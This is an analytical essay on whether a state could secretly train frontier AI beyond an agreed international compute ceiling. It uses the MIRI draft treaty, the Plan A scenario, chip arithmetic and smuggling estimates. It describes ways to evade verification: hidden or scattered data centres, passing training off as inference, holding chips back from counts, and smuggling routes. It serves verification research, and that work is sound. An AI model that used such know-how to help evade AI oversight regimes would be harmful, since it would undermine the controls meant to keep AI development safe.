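# Could a State Secretly Train Frontier AI Beyond an Agreed Ceiling?

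## What a secret programme would have to do

A ceiling on AI training is an agreed limit on how far anyone may go in building more powerful AI systems. It could be set as an amount of computation or a level of capability. Numerical limits have a precedent in arms control. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. Each party to such a limit has some reason to cheat and wants to know whether the others are cheating. Here, a secret programme is a state-directed effort to train AI beyond the ceiling while hiding the work from other states.

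No such ceiling binds anyone in December 2026, though calls for limits have increased during the year. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs had asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development should that become necessary. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In November OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a Paris Call that promises shutdown mechanisms, but a French safety group thinks it lacks means of enforcement (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

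### Training and why it takes so many chips

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the search for parameter values that produce good outputs. A computer runs examples through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers start with pre-training on a vast body of text and other data, then adapt the result in a shorter stage called post-training. Running the finished model for users is called inference. The same chips can be used for training and inference, so an inspector can't tell from the chips alone which one they are being used for.

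Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition, so people measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. AI chips carry out huge numbers of these operations at the same time. One H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. Analysts use the H100 as a unit of computing power, so a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents has the computing power of 1,000 H100s, whichever chips it contains. Real runs achieve only a fraction of the peak speed, called the utilisation, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

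A single H100 at 50% utilisation, working at a reduced precision that doubles its speed, would need about 32 years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand of them would need 12 days, and the largest runs of recent years have been far bigger than this. The chips also have to exchange intermediate results constantly, so developers put them close together and join them with very fast links, usually in a large, expensive building that gives off a lot of heat.

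### Two published designs for a ceiling

The more detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In November 2025 its governance team published a complete draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagine a coalition under American and Chinese leadership, with these rules on training:

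| Size of run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The state reports the run in advance, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, including further training of models that predate the treaty |

A second set of rules covers the chips. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Chips count as one cluster if they share a building or are connected by fast links. States have 120 days to submit a register of the chips' location, type and quantity, and must update it at least every 90 days.

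The limit on unregistered clusters helps enforce the limits on training. At 50% utilisation and reduced precision, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where training is banned. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore do training that should be monitored, but would find the ban hard to break. The post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP is easier to break, because the same 16 chips could pass it in about ten weeks while remaining legal and unmonitored. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and allow for lowering the cluster limit to eight chips.

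The ceiling limits computation rather than capability because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, while inspectors can measure computation. But as algorithms improve, a fixed ceiling allows more capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what once took about 80 times as much. The draft therefore also bans much research on AI methods, so a secret programme would have to hide any such research as well as its training runs.

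The other design is a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, and the world puts off superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public in the meantime. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the deal would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move them all into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. AI companies keep training new models there, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raise at the same rate until the mid-2030s, when they pause at roughly the level of the best human minds.

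A ceiling on capability is harder to police than one on computation. An inspector can count chips and hours, but has to test a model to learn what it can do, and a state will not submit a secret model for testing. *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work*, by a member of the Plan A team, acknowledges something similar. It describes a version of the plan that mainly limits computing power, with less weight on limiting algorithms, as more enforceable.

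What a state could gain by cheating also depends on the design. Under the MIRI draft, everyone else's AI development nearly stops, so a fairly modest hidden cluster could put a state in the lead. Under Plan A, legal projects keep advancing. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast episode about the plan, report the argument that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the legal ones. That seems right for the early 2030s, but the argument is weaker for the pause, when the legal projects stop and a hidden one has years to catch up.

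### Three routes to a breach

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) divides violations into unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training. The most important factors for a state that wants to cheat are where the chips are and whether anyone else knows about them.

The state could put undeclared chips in a hidden data centre. This is the simplest route for engineers, who could build and run the site much like any other, but it carries the greatest risk of discovery. Scher and colleagues think finding a site with 100,000 chips is easy and finding one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that a large site would probably be found. The same team thought in 2025 that large secret state-run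 AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but worried that this would change as governments recognised the stakes. A state that started building before signing an agreement would have a head start on inspectors.

The programme could instead scatter undeclared chips over many sites, each small enough to pass for an ordinary server room, and train one model across all of them. Each site would be much harder to find, but the engineering would be harder too, because chips that need to exchange results constantly would have to do so over ordinary long-distance networks. The programme would also have more sites to staff and supply, and an inspector would need to come across only one of them.

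The state could also use declared chips for forbidden work, running the training in a known facility and passing it off as something permitted, such as inference. This route offers by far the most hardware, since Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. It is also where inspectors would be strongest. Under the MIRI draft, they would have cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and the right to rerun declared workloads to see whether the results match. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* likens an unapproved run under on-site inspection to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. That confidence depends on equipment that is still in development. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology in Plan A will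 take one to two years. Until inspectors have it, the safe course is to switch off any chips whose use they cannot verify, as in the MIRI draft.

A state could also combine these routes, or break the ceiling openly. An open breach is a serious problem for any agreement, but the remedy is enforcement, and better detection would not help much.

### Suspicion, confidence and proof

Whether a programme has escaped detection depends on how much the other side needs to know.

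A state can come under suspicion on very little evidence, such as chips that leave a factory and never turn up at a declared site, or a group of well-known researchers who stop publishing. Scher and colleagues expect suspicion from the first day of any agreement, with China assuming that the United States is hiding chips and the United States assuming the same of China. If they are right, a state will be suspected whether or not it runs a secret programme. Suspicion can still lead other parties to direct satellites and spies to the right place, or to request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site they find doubtful.

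Confidence means that a government believes the finding enough to act on it, by imposing sanctions, sabotaging the project or restarting its own training. The evidence may be an intercepted call or an agent inside the programme, and the government may never be able to show it to anyone. Scher and colleagues call it a significant challenge to give parties "justified confidence" that a rival has no secret project, since a state could sabotage its own count of domestic chips. Inspectors who find nothing may therefore be unable to tell whether a state is complying or hiding a project well.

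Publicly usable proof is evidence that a government can show to allies, an inspectorate or the press, as the United States did at the United Nations in 1962 with aerial photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Such proof is harder to produce for AI than for missiles, because a photograph can show a data centre but not what its chips are computing, and the accused state will have an innocent explanation ready. Releasing better evidence may expose its source.

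A secret programme could draw suspicion within months, run for years without a rival becoming confident that it exists, and never be publicly proven. The detection lag is the time from the start of the programme until a rival is confident, because that is the level of certainty a rival needs when deciding whether to respond. A rival that cannot act without a coalition may have to wait longer, until it has proof.

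### Four things to hide at once

Whichever route it chose, a secret programme would need chips, sites with power, people with the right know-how, and time.

A secret programme would need chips, which come from a very narrow supply chain. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The chips need buildings and electricity. Anthropic expected in 2025 that frontier training would require data centres of five gigawatts by 2028, about the output of five large nuclear reactors, though a programme that aimed lower could use much less. The programme would also need skilled researchers. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. With so few, an intelligence service could notice if some of them disappeared from view.

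The length of the programme affects the other three. Using fewer chips reduces the power and space a state needs, but training takes longer, so the state has to keep everyone quiet for longer. It has to hide all four together for long enough to finish, which is much harder than hiding any one of them. If a state had an 80% chance of concealing each, and the chances were independent, it would have about a 41% chance of concealing all four. The chances are not independent, because a defector can give away the site and a tight security service protects everything at once, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

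The Plan A team estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten, which leaves 1.5% that a determined cheat might keep. In a comment under Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the team writes that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading labs had before the deal, even if the state had prepared well in advance. The team member gives such a project around a 10% chance of reaching AI that outperforms top human experts, undetected, before 2040, and puts the chance that the deal falls apart or badly degrades by then at about 50%.

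## How much computing a breach would take

The size of a training run comes from one multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

At 40% utilisation, which is a reasonable guess, 100,000 H100-equivalents would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Each chip has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Ten thousand chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time. Sixteen chips, the most that the MIRI draft allows outside declared facilities, would perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year.

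The table lists these results alongside proposed or adopted limits and Epoch AI's estimates for real training runs. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models. The two right-hand columns give the number of H100-equivalents needed to reach each total at 40% utilisation.

| Total FLOP | What it corresponds to | Chips, if the run lasts 90 days | Chips, if it lasts a year |
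|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | MIRI draft: limit on post-training | 32 | 8 |
| 2 × 10²³ | 16 chips running for a year | 65 | 16 |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft: ban on training | 320 | 80 |
| 10²⁵ | Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 3,200 | 800 |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023) | 6,800 | 1,700 |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 chips running for 90 days | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 100,000 chips running for 90 days | 100,000 | 25,000 |
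| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 (xAI, 2025), the largest known run | 160,000 | 40,000 |

The European number is not a ceiling. A developer may go above it but then takes on extra legal duties.

Training with half as many chips takes twice as long, so a state that could wait a year would need about a quarter of the chips that a 90-day run takes. gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, that the usual outside estimate for the length of the largest runs is three to four months. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. A company can't keep extending a run indefinitely, because a competitor who starts later with newer chips and better methods may finish with a better model. A secret programme would face less of this pressure if an agreement had stopped everyone else.

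Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, also use 40%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume only 15% to 35% for pre-training at two Chinese companies. They expect those companies to use the H800, a chip with the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips. At 20% utilisation, every chip count in the table doubles. Grok 4 suggests that utilisation could instead be higher than 40%. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours, or about 102 days on 100,000 chips. Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time at the standard precision would need a utilisation of about 57%. xAI may have run its chips unusually well or done part of the work at a lower precision, or the estimate of either chip-hours or FLOP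 may be somewhat off. An error of a factor of two in either direction is quite possible in any of these figures.

### The largest runs in 2026

Grok 4 is well over a year old, and laboratories have released much stronger models since. None of those models has a well-supported public estimate of the size of its training run, but there are two rough ways to guess it.

One way to estimate the size of a frontier training run is to extend the trend. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extending that growth from Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, gives about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the middle of 2026. Another way is to start from the chips that laboratories have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. A training run using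 a quarter of that capacity for 90 days would have reached about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The largest training runs of 2026 probably used between 1 and 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, two to six times as much as Grok 4's. At 40% utilisation, a run of that size would need 325,000 to 975,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days. This estimate is a guess, but a state that wanted to match the frontier would have to plan for a run of roughly this size.

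A bigger run doesn't always mean a newer or better model. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less computing for the final training of GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But developing GPT-5 probably took more computing in total, including experiments. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

### Chips for everything except the final run

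The final run is the one that produces the model a company releases. It uses a surprisingly small share of the chips. Denain and Wu took three companies' spending on computing for research and development and compared it with the estimated cost of their final runs:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
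| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about 10 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about 8 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about 4 |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model, Hailuo 02. Excluding the Hailuo family lowers the share to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes spending on video research.

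Denain and Wu caution that these are shares of spending, not FLOP, since experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Spending is the better measure for counting chips, because a company pays for an idle chip much as it pays for a busy one, and a secret programme would have to hide both.

Much of the rest goes to experiments. Developers test ideas in small runs, then retest the ones that work at a larger size before committing months of chip time to them. Some of those runs fail, and some produce models that the company never releases. Berg and Ho expect even a national project with almost unlimited money to need time for this, and suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took more time and human effort than expected.

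A secret programme couldn't save much computing by keeping all its experiments tiny. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little in small runs, or even make them worse, and help only as the run grows. In his illustration, which uses invented numbers, a method improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. A team that tested only at the smaller size would probably discard it.

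Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of chips for the FLOP it delivers. In this stage of post-training, the model attempts tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or writing software, and a program or another model scores the attempts. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Most of the chip time is spent producing the attempts. This is inference, which uses chips less fully than training. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation here, and as little as 1% in part of their calculation. At 10%, reinforcement learning takes four times as many chips as pre-training with the same number of FLOP.

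Better data can also reduce the computing a breach would take. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public model designs and public datasets of 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for each. The better data of 2025 improved the models as much as a twelvefold increase in computing would, and the better designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. A secret programme could download public datasets like these, but to improve on them it would need chips of its own, because developers increasingly use models to filter text and write new training examples.

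Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also count the computing used by AI systems that help a laboratory's own researchers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the evaluation group METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up. To get the same help, a secret programme would have to run its AI assistants on hidden chips too, or risk sending its secrets to chips run by someone else.

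A secret programme would not need chips to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between research and development and serving about a billion users. If that split still held in December, the research half was about 870,000 H100-equivalents. Those chips could have supplied the 246 million H100-hours used to train Grok 4 in 12 days.

To repeat Grok 4 over a year, a state would need about 40,000 chips for the final run, but between 180,000 and 420,000 for its whole programme if it divided its computing as one of the three companies above did. It might manage with fewer, because the companies' totals cover research for several products and a follower can skip experiments whose results are already known. Denain and Wu looked for evidence that followers save computing this way and found only weak signs of it. MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses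 of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude for use in training, spends a larger share on final runs, but Z.ai, which is also behind the frontier, doesn't.

The amount of computing needed would also depend on the terms of the agreement. Under Plan A all AI research is public, so a cheating state could use the results of the legal projects' experiments instead of running its own. Under the MIRI draft it could start from whatever was known when research stopped, but would have to use its own hidden chips to discover anything further.

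### Low and high ceilings

Breaking a low ceiling takes few chips. Under the MIRI draft, 320 would be enough in 90 days. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. One such site alone would pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in six days.

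A state would have to go far past the ceiling to gain an advantage. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computing as the ceiling allows, and the MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models. A new model trained just past the ceiling would therefore be much worse than what the state could run legally.

The exception is further training of an existing model, where 400 chips doing reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation would pass the draft's lower limit in a month. This breach would need the least additional computing, because the state would start with a model that a frontier laboratory had already trained. It is unclear how much a few hundred chips could add to a model that has already had extensive post-training, but it is probably not much unless the state also had a better method.

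The higher the ceiling, the larger the programme needed to breach it. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a ceiling there would ban something that many companies have already done. Breaching a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. Epoch AI dates the first model above that level to February 2025 and projects about 30 by the start of 2027. If governments froze training at the 2026 frontier, guessed above to be 1 to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, just passing the limit within a year would take 80,000 to 240,000 chips, not counting any experiments.

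Matching an unrestricted frontier is harder still, because the frontier keeps advancing. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run in two years' time would be 25 times the size of today's. Berg and Ho estimated that an American national project spending as large a share of the economy as the Apollo programme did at its peak, about $244 billion a year, could reach 27 million H100-equivalents and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. Nobody could do that secretly, but it shows how much larger an open breach by the richest state could be than a hidden one.

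Some proposed limits don't correspond to a fixed number of chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to base shared safety standards on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Laboratories would agree on levels of loss and stop at each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. The loss a training run reaches depends on its data and methods as well as its size, and data and methods can change quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's own code had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. gw suspects that OpenAI was mainly catching up after two years of failing to scale up its pre-training,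 and that may well be right. Even so, a January estimate of how many chips it took to reach a given loss would have been out of date by the summer.

Loss also does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage of training, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to the proposal. A state could stay within a loss limit and use its hidden chips for that stage instead.

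### Better algorithms

The threefold yearly saving from better algorithms that Scher and colleagues cite is a typical estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three similar ones: Epoch AI's halving every eight months, a threefold yearly gain from Gundlach and colleagues, and a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. At threefold, a model as capable as Grok 4, which would have taken about 160,000 chips for 90 days with 2025 methods, would take 54,000 with 2026 methods, 18,000 a year later and 6,000 the year after that. The current rate may be higher. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing does not explain the doubled pace at Anthropic, though METR's estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times. If the pace of algorithmic progress alone had doubled, the yearly factor would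 be nearer nine than three. A ceiling on FLOP would be no easier to break, because 10²⁶ FLOP takes the same number of chips whatever the method, but a cheat would gain more by breaking it. Under a ceiling on capability, a breach takes fewer chips every year, provided that the cheat knows the new methods.

### From tens of thousands of chips to a million and a half

If a state hid 50,000 H100-equivalents and ran them for a year, they would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the final training run used between a tenth and a quarter of that, as at the three companies, it would total roughly 10²⁶ FLOP, far below the 2026 frontier. But after two more years of threefold annual progress in methods, a run of that size would be equivalent to about 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, which is about where the frontier is now. Tens of thousands of chips could therefore be enough for a patient state whose rivals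 had stopped, as long as it found or stole the better methods. The Plan A team member's fraction for a covert project, one-thirtieth, would be about 58,000 chips if applied to OpenAI's total at the end of 2025.

A state that wanted to move faster, or one whose rivals kept advancing, would need computing closer to that of a leading laboratory. In December 2025 Epoch AI's central estimates were 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI (the maker of Grok), 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.74 million for OpenAI. A secret programme with 1.5 million H100-equivalents and no customers to serve would probably have had more computing for research than any of them. With the same split as before, it could complete a final training run of about 2 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, enough to match or pass the likely frontier of 2026. A programme that offered a real advantage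 would therefore need between tens of thousands and about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, depending mostly on how long it could wait and whether its rivals kept advancing.

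## Getting the chips without being noticed

An eight-chip AI server fits on an ordinary pallet, so a state could hide a few of them almost anywhere. Hiding thousands of chips is harder, because each costs about $30,000 and is usually invoiced at every step from the factory through the server maker and distributor to the buyer. Scher and Thiergart advise inspectors to track chips and their supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres, which may be small and scattered.

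A state could hold back chips it already owns when an agreement starts, smuggle them in from abroad, or make them on production lines that inspectors aren't counting.

### Holding chips back before the first count

An agreement that covers chips has to begin with a count of the chips each state has, and a state that wanted a secret programme could leave some of its chips out of the count. It would have bought them legally, before anyone had a reason to watch, so there would be no smuggling to uncover.

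Most of the evidence would be in old sales records. Nvidia knows which server makers and distributors it supplied, TSMC knows how many chips it made for each customer, and customs offices have import declarations. Astral Codex Ten explains that Plan A relies on customer records like these to find the chips that aren't in giant data centres. If China hid Nvidia chips, many of the records would be in Taiwan and the United States, where the Chinese government couldn't alter them. China would need American cooperation to see Nvidia's records if the United States hid the chips. Chips that Huawei designs and its partner SMIC manufactures are harder for outsiders to count, because the full records are in China.

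Inspectors would take the number of chips that a state had made or imported and subtract those it had exported, scrapped or declared, which would leave the number missing. But a small error in a large total can hide a large stock. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, compares two independent estimates, one of them inferred from the computing that China's models need. Both came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the newsletter claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten. Even a 5% error would amount to 140,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the smaller programmes described above. Inspectors who could read company accounts should do much better, but a manufacturer's accounts usually end with the first buyer, and some chips will have changed owners since.

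A state would also have plenty of warning before a treaty took effect. Plans for American controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, leaked nearly six months before the controls took effect in December 2024. *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, reports that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. Negotiating an AI treaty would probably take longer than that, and much of the negotiation would be public. Of the three ways to get undeclared chips, holding them back looks like the easiest for any state that already has a large AI industry.

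It might be possible to verify where newer chips are. In one design that Scher and Thiergart discuss, a chip replies to messages from servers in known places, signing each reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip must be nearby. However, a state that extracted the key could send the replies from somewhere else. The method also requires new chips or a second processor fitted beside each old one, so it would not help find chips that a state had already hidden.

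### Smuggling chips from abroad

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions for most of that time. This smuggling is the best available evidence of how many chips can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed estimate. It works out the number in two ways, from chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from chips on sale in China.

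For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI collected the cases that prosecutors and journalists had reported for 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of the computing power. In the larger one, the US Department of Justice charged three people. Prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining cases range from six chips to 10,000.

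The reported cases are mostly allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore discounted the reported total, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that gets detected, which is largely a guess. Epoch AI's central figure is 25%, partly because investigators catch about a quarter of tax evasion and about a third of corporate fraud. Its range is 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%.

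The resale estimate starts with the Chinese grey market, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. Following earlier work, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. As a rough check, 75 sellers at 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 a year. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of the chips go through dealers, so it added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

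Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation to combine the many uncertain numbers. A computer draws a random value for each quantity from its plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the answer is.

| Estimate of chips smuggled to China through 2025 | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| From diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
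| From resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median is about a third of China's AI computing power at the time and 3% of the world's. Most of the chips arrived in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 480,000 H100-equivalents that year, three times as many as in 2024.

The combined range is probably too narrow. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of results, which shrinks the range by assuming that their errors partly cancel. The errors would not cancel if both methods missed the same chips. A shipment that a security service arranged for its own use might never appear in an indictment or a dealer's stock, and a state running a secret programme would want that kind of shipment.

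Other estimates are similar, but they are not independent. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, who writes for ChinaTalk, built on that figure to reach a cumulative 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI modelled its resale estimate on the same CNAS work. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it warns that the data are patchy and probably unreliable.

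The smugglers often used simple methods. CNAS describes overseas shell companies and shipments labelled as tea or toys. Epoch AI counts the 2,400 chips in one $120 million order as diverted, even though the order was large enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia staff.

In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) traced some of the routes using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Kondi also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The third route was the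 company Megaspeed, whose imports totalled $4.6 billion and whose owners may have ties to China.

At the price the universities paid, the 50 shipments would contain about 440 chips. Adding the university purchases brings the total to about 500, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the problem, since they cover only chips the documents mention explicitly. Public records like these are useful for finding routes and front companies, but they are a poor measure of how many chips have passed through them.

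Overall, the smuggling record is encouraging for a state that wants to cheat. Hundreds of thousands of chips reached China despite American controls, and the public still doesn't know where most of them are. But within months of the end of 2025, outsiders had estimated the total to within a factor of about five. Investigators who catch a smuggler can also use the smuggler's records to uncover years of earlier deals. In the Supermicro case, American officials had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the public heard of it.

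A treaty would make it harder in some ways to get chips secretly, and easier in others. Today smugglers work around one country's rules, and buyers in China can advertise openly for what they need. If China and the United States both enforced the limits, the open market would shrink and manufacturers would have to check where their chips went after the sale. But a state programme could use diplomats, front companies and a security service, and would have no reason to advertise. A rival could learn from estimates like Epoch AI's that chips were missing, but not where they were.

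### Making chips in undeclared production

To make an AI chip, a factory uses light to print circuits onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. It tests the dies, discards the faulty ones, and packages the good ones with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Several of these steps depend on a few companies.

The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC manufacturing process, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants are likely to support it. Two or three companies also dominate high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues conclude that inspectors could monitor this supply chain fairly easily and that a state would struggle to copy it in secret. Under their draft, factories would have cameras, and inspectors would count components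 at successive stages of production, including discarded faulty parts.

China is building its own chip supply chain, which weakens these chokepoints. SMIC, its largest contract chipmaker, makes AI chips with an older process that doesn't need ASML's most advanced machines. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, conservatively forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories. For 2026, it targeted up to 1.6 million dies for its Ascend AI chips, including dies already in stock, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Another Chinese designer, Cambricon, was aiming for 500,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but it competes with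 Huawei for SMIC's wafers.

Scarce memory limits how many of these dies can become finished chips, though the numbers sound large next to the needs of a secret programme. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In 2025 analysts expected CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, to make enough memory in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. Each 910C has about four-fifths of the computing power of an H100, so these chips would provide 200,000 to 240,000 H100-equivalents.

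Huawei's best chips are also slower than Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* put the gap at about five times and forecast that it would reach seventeen times by 2027, but it relied on a roadmap that Huawei has since accelerated. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, while admitting that it could not meet demand. The 960 goes on sale in 2027, and The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) lists memory designed in-house as one way Huawei is narrowing the gap.

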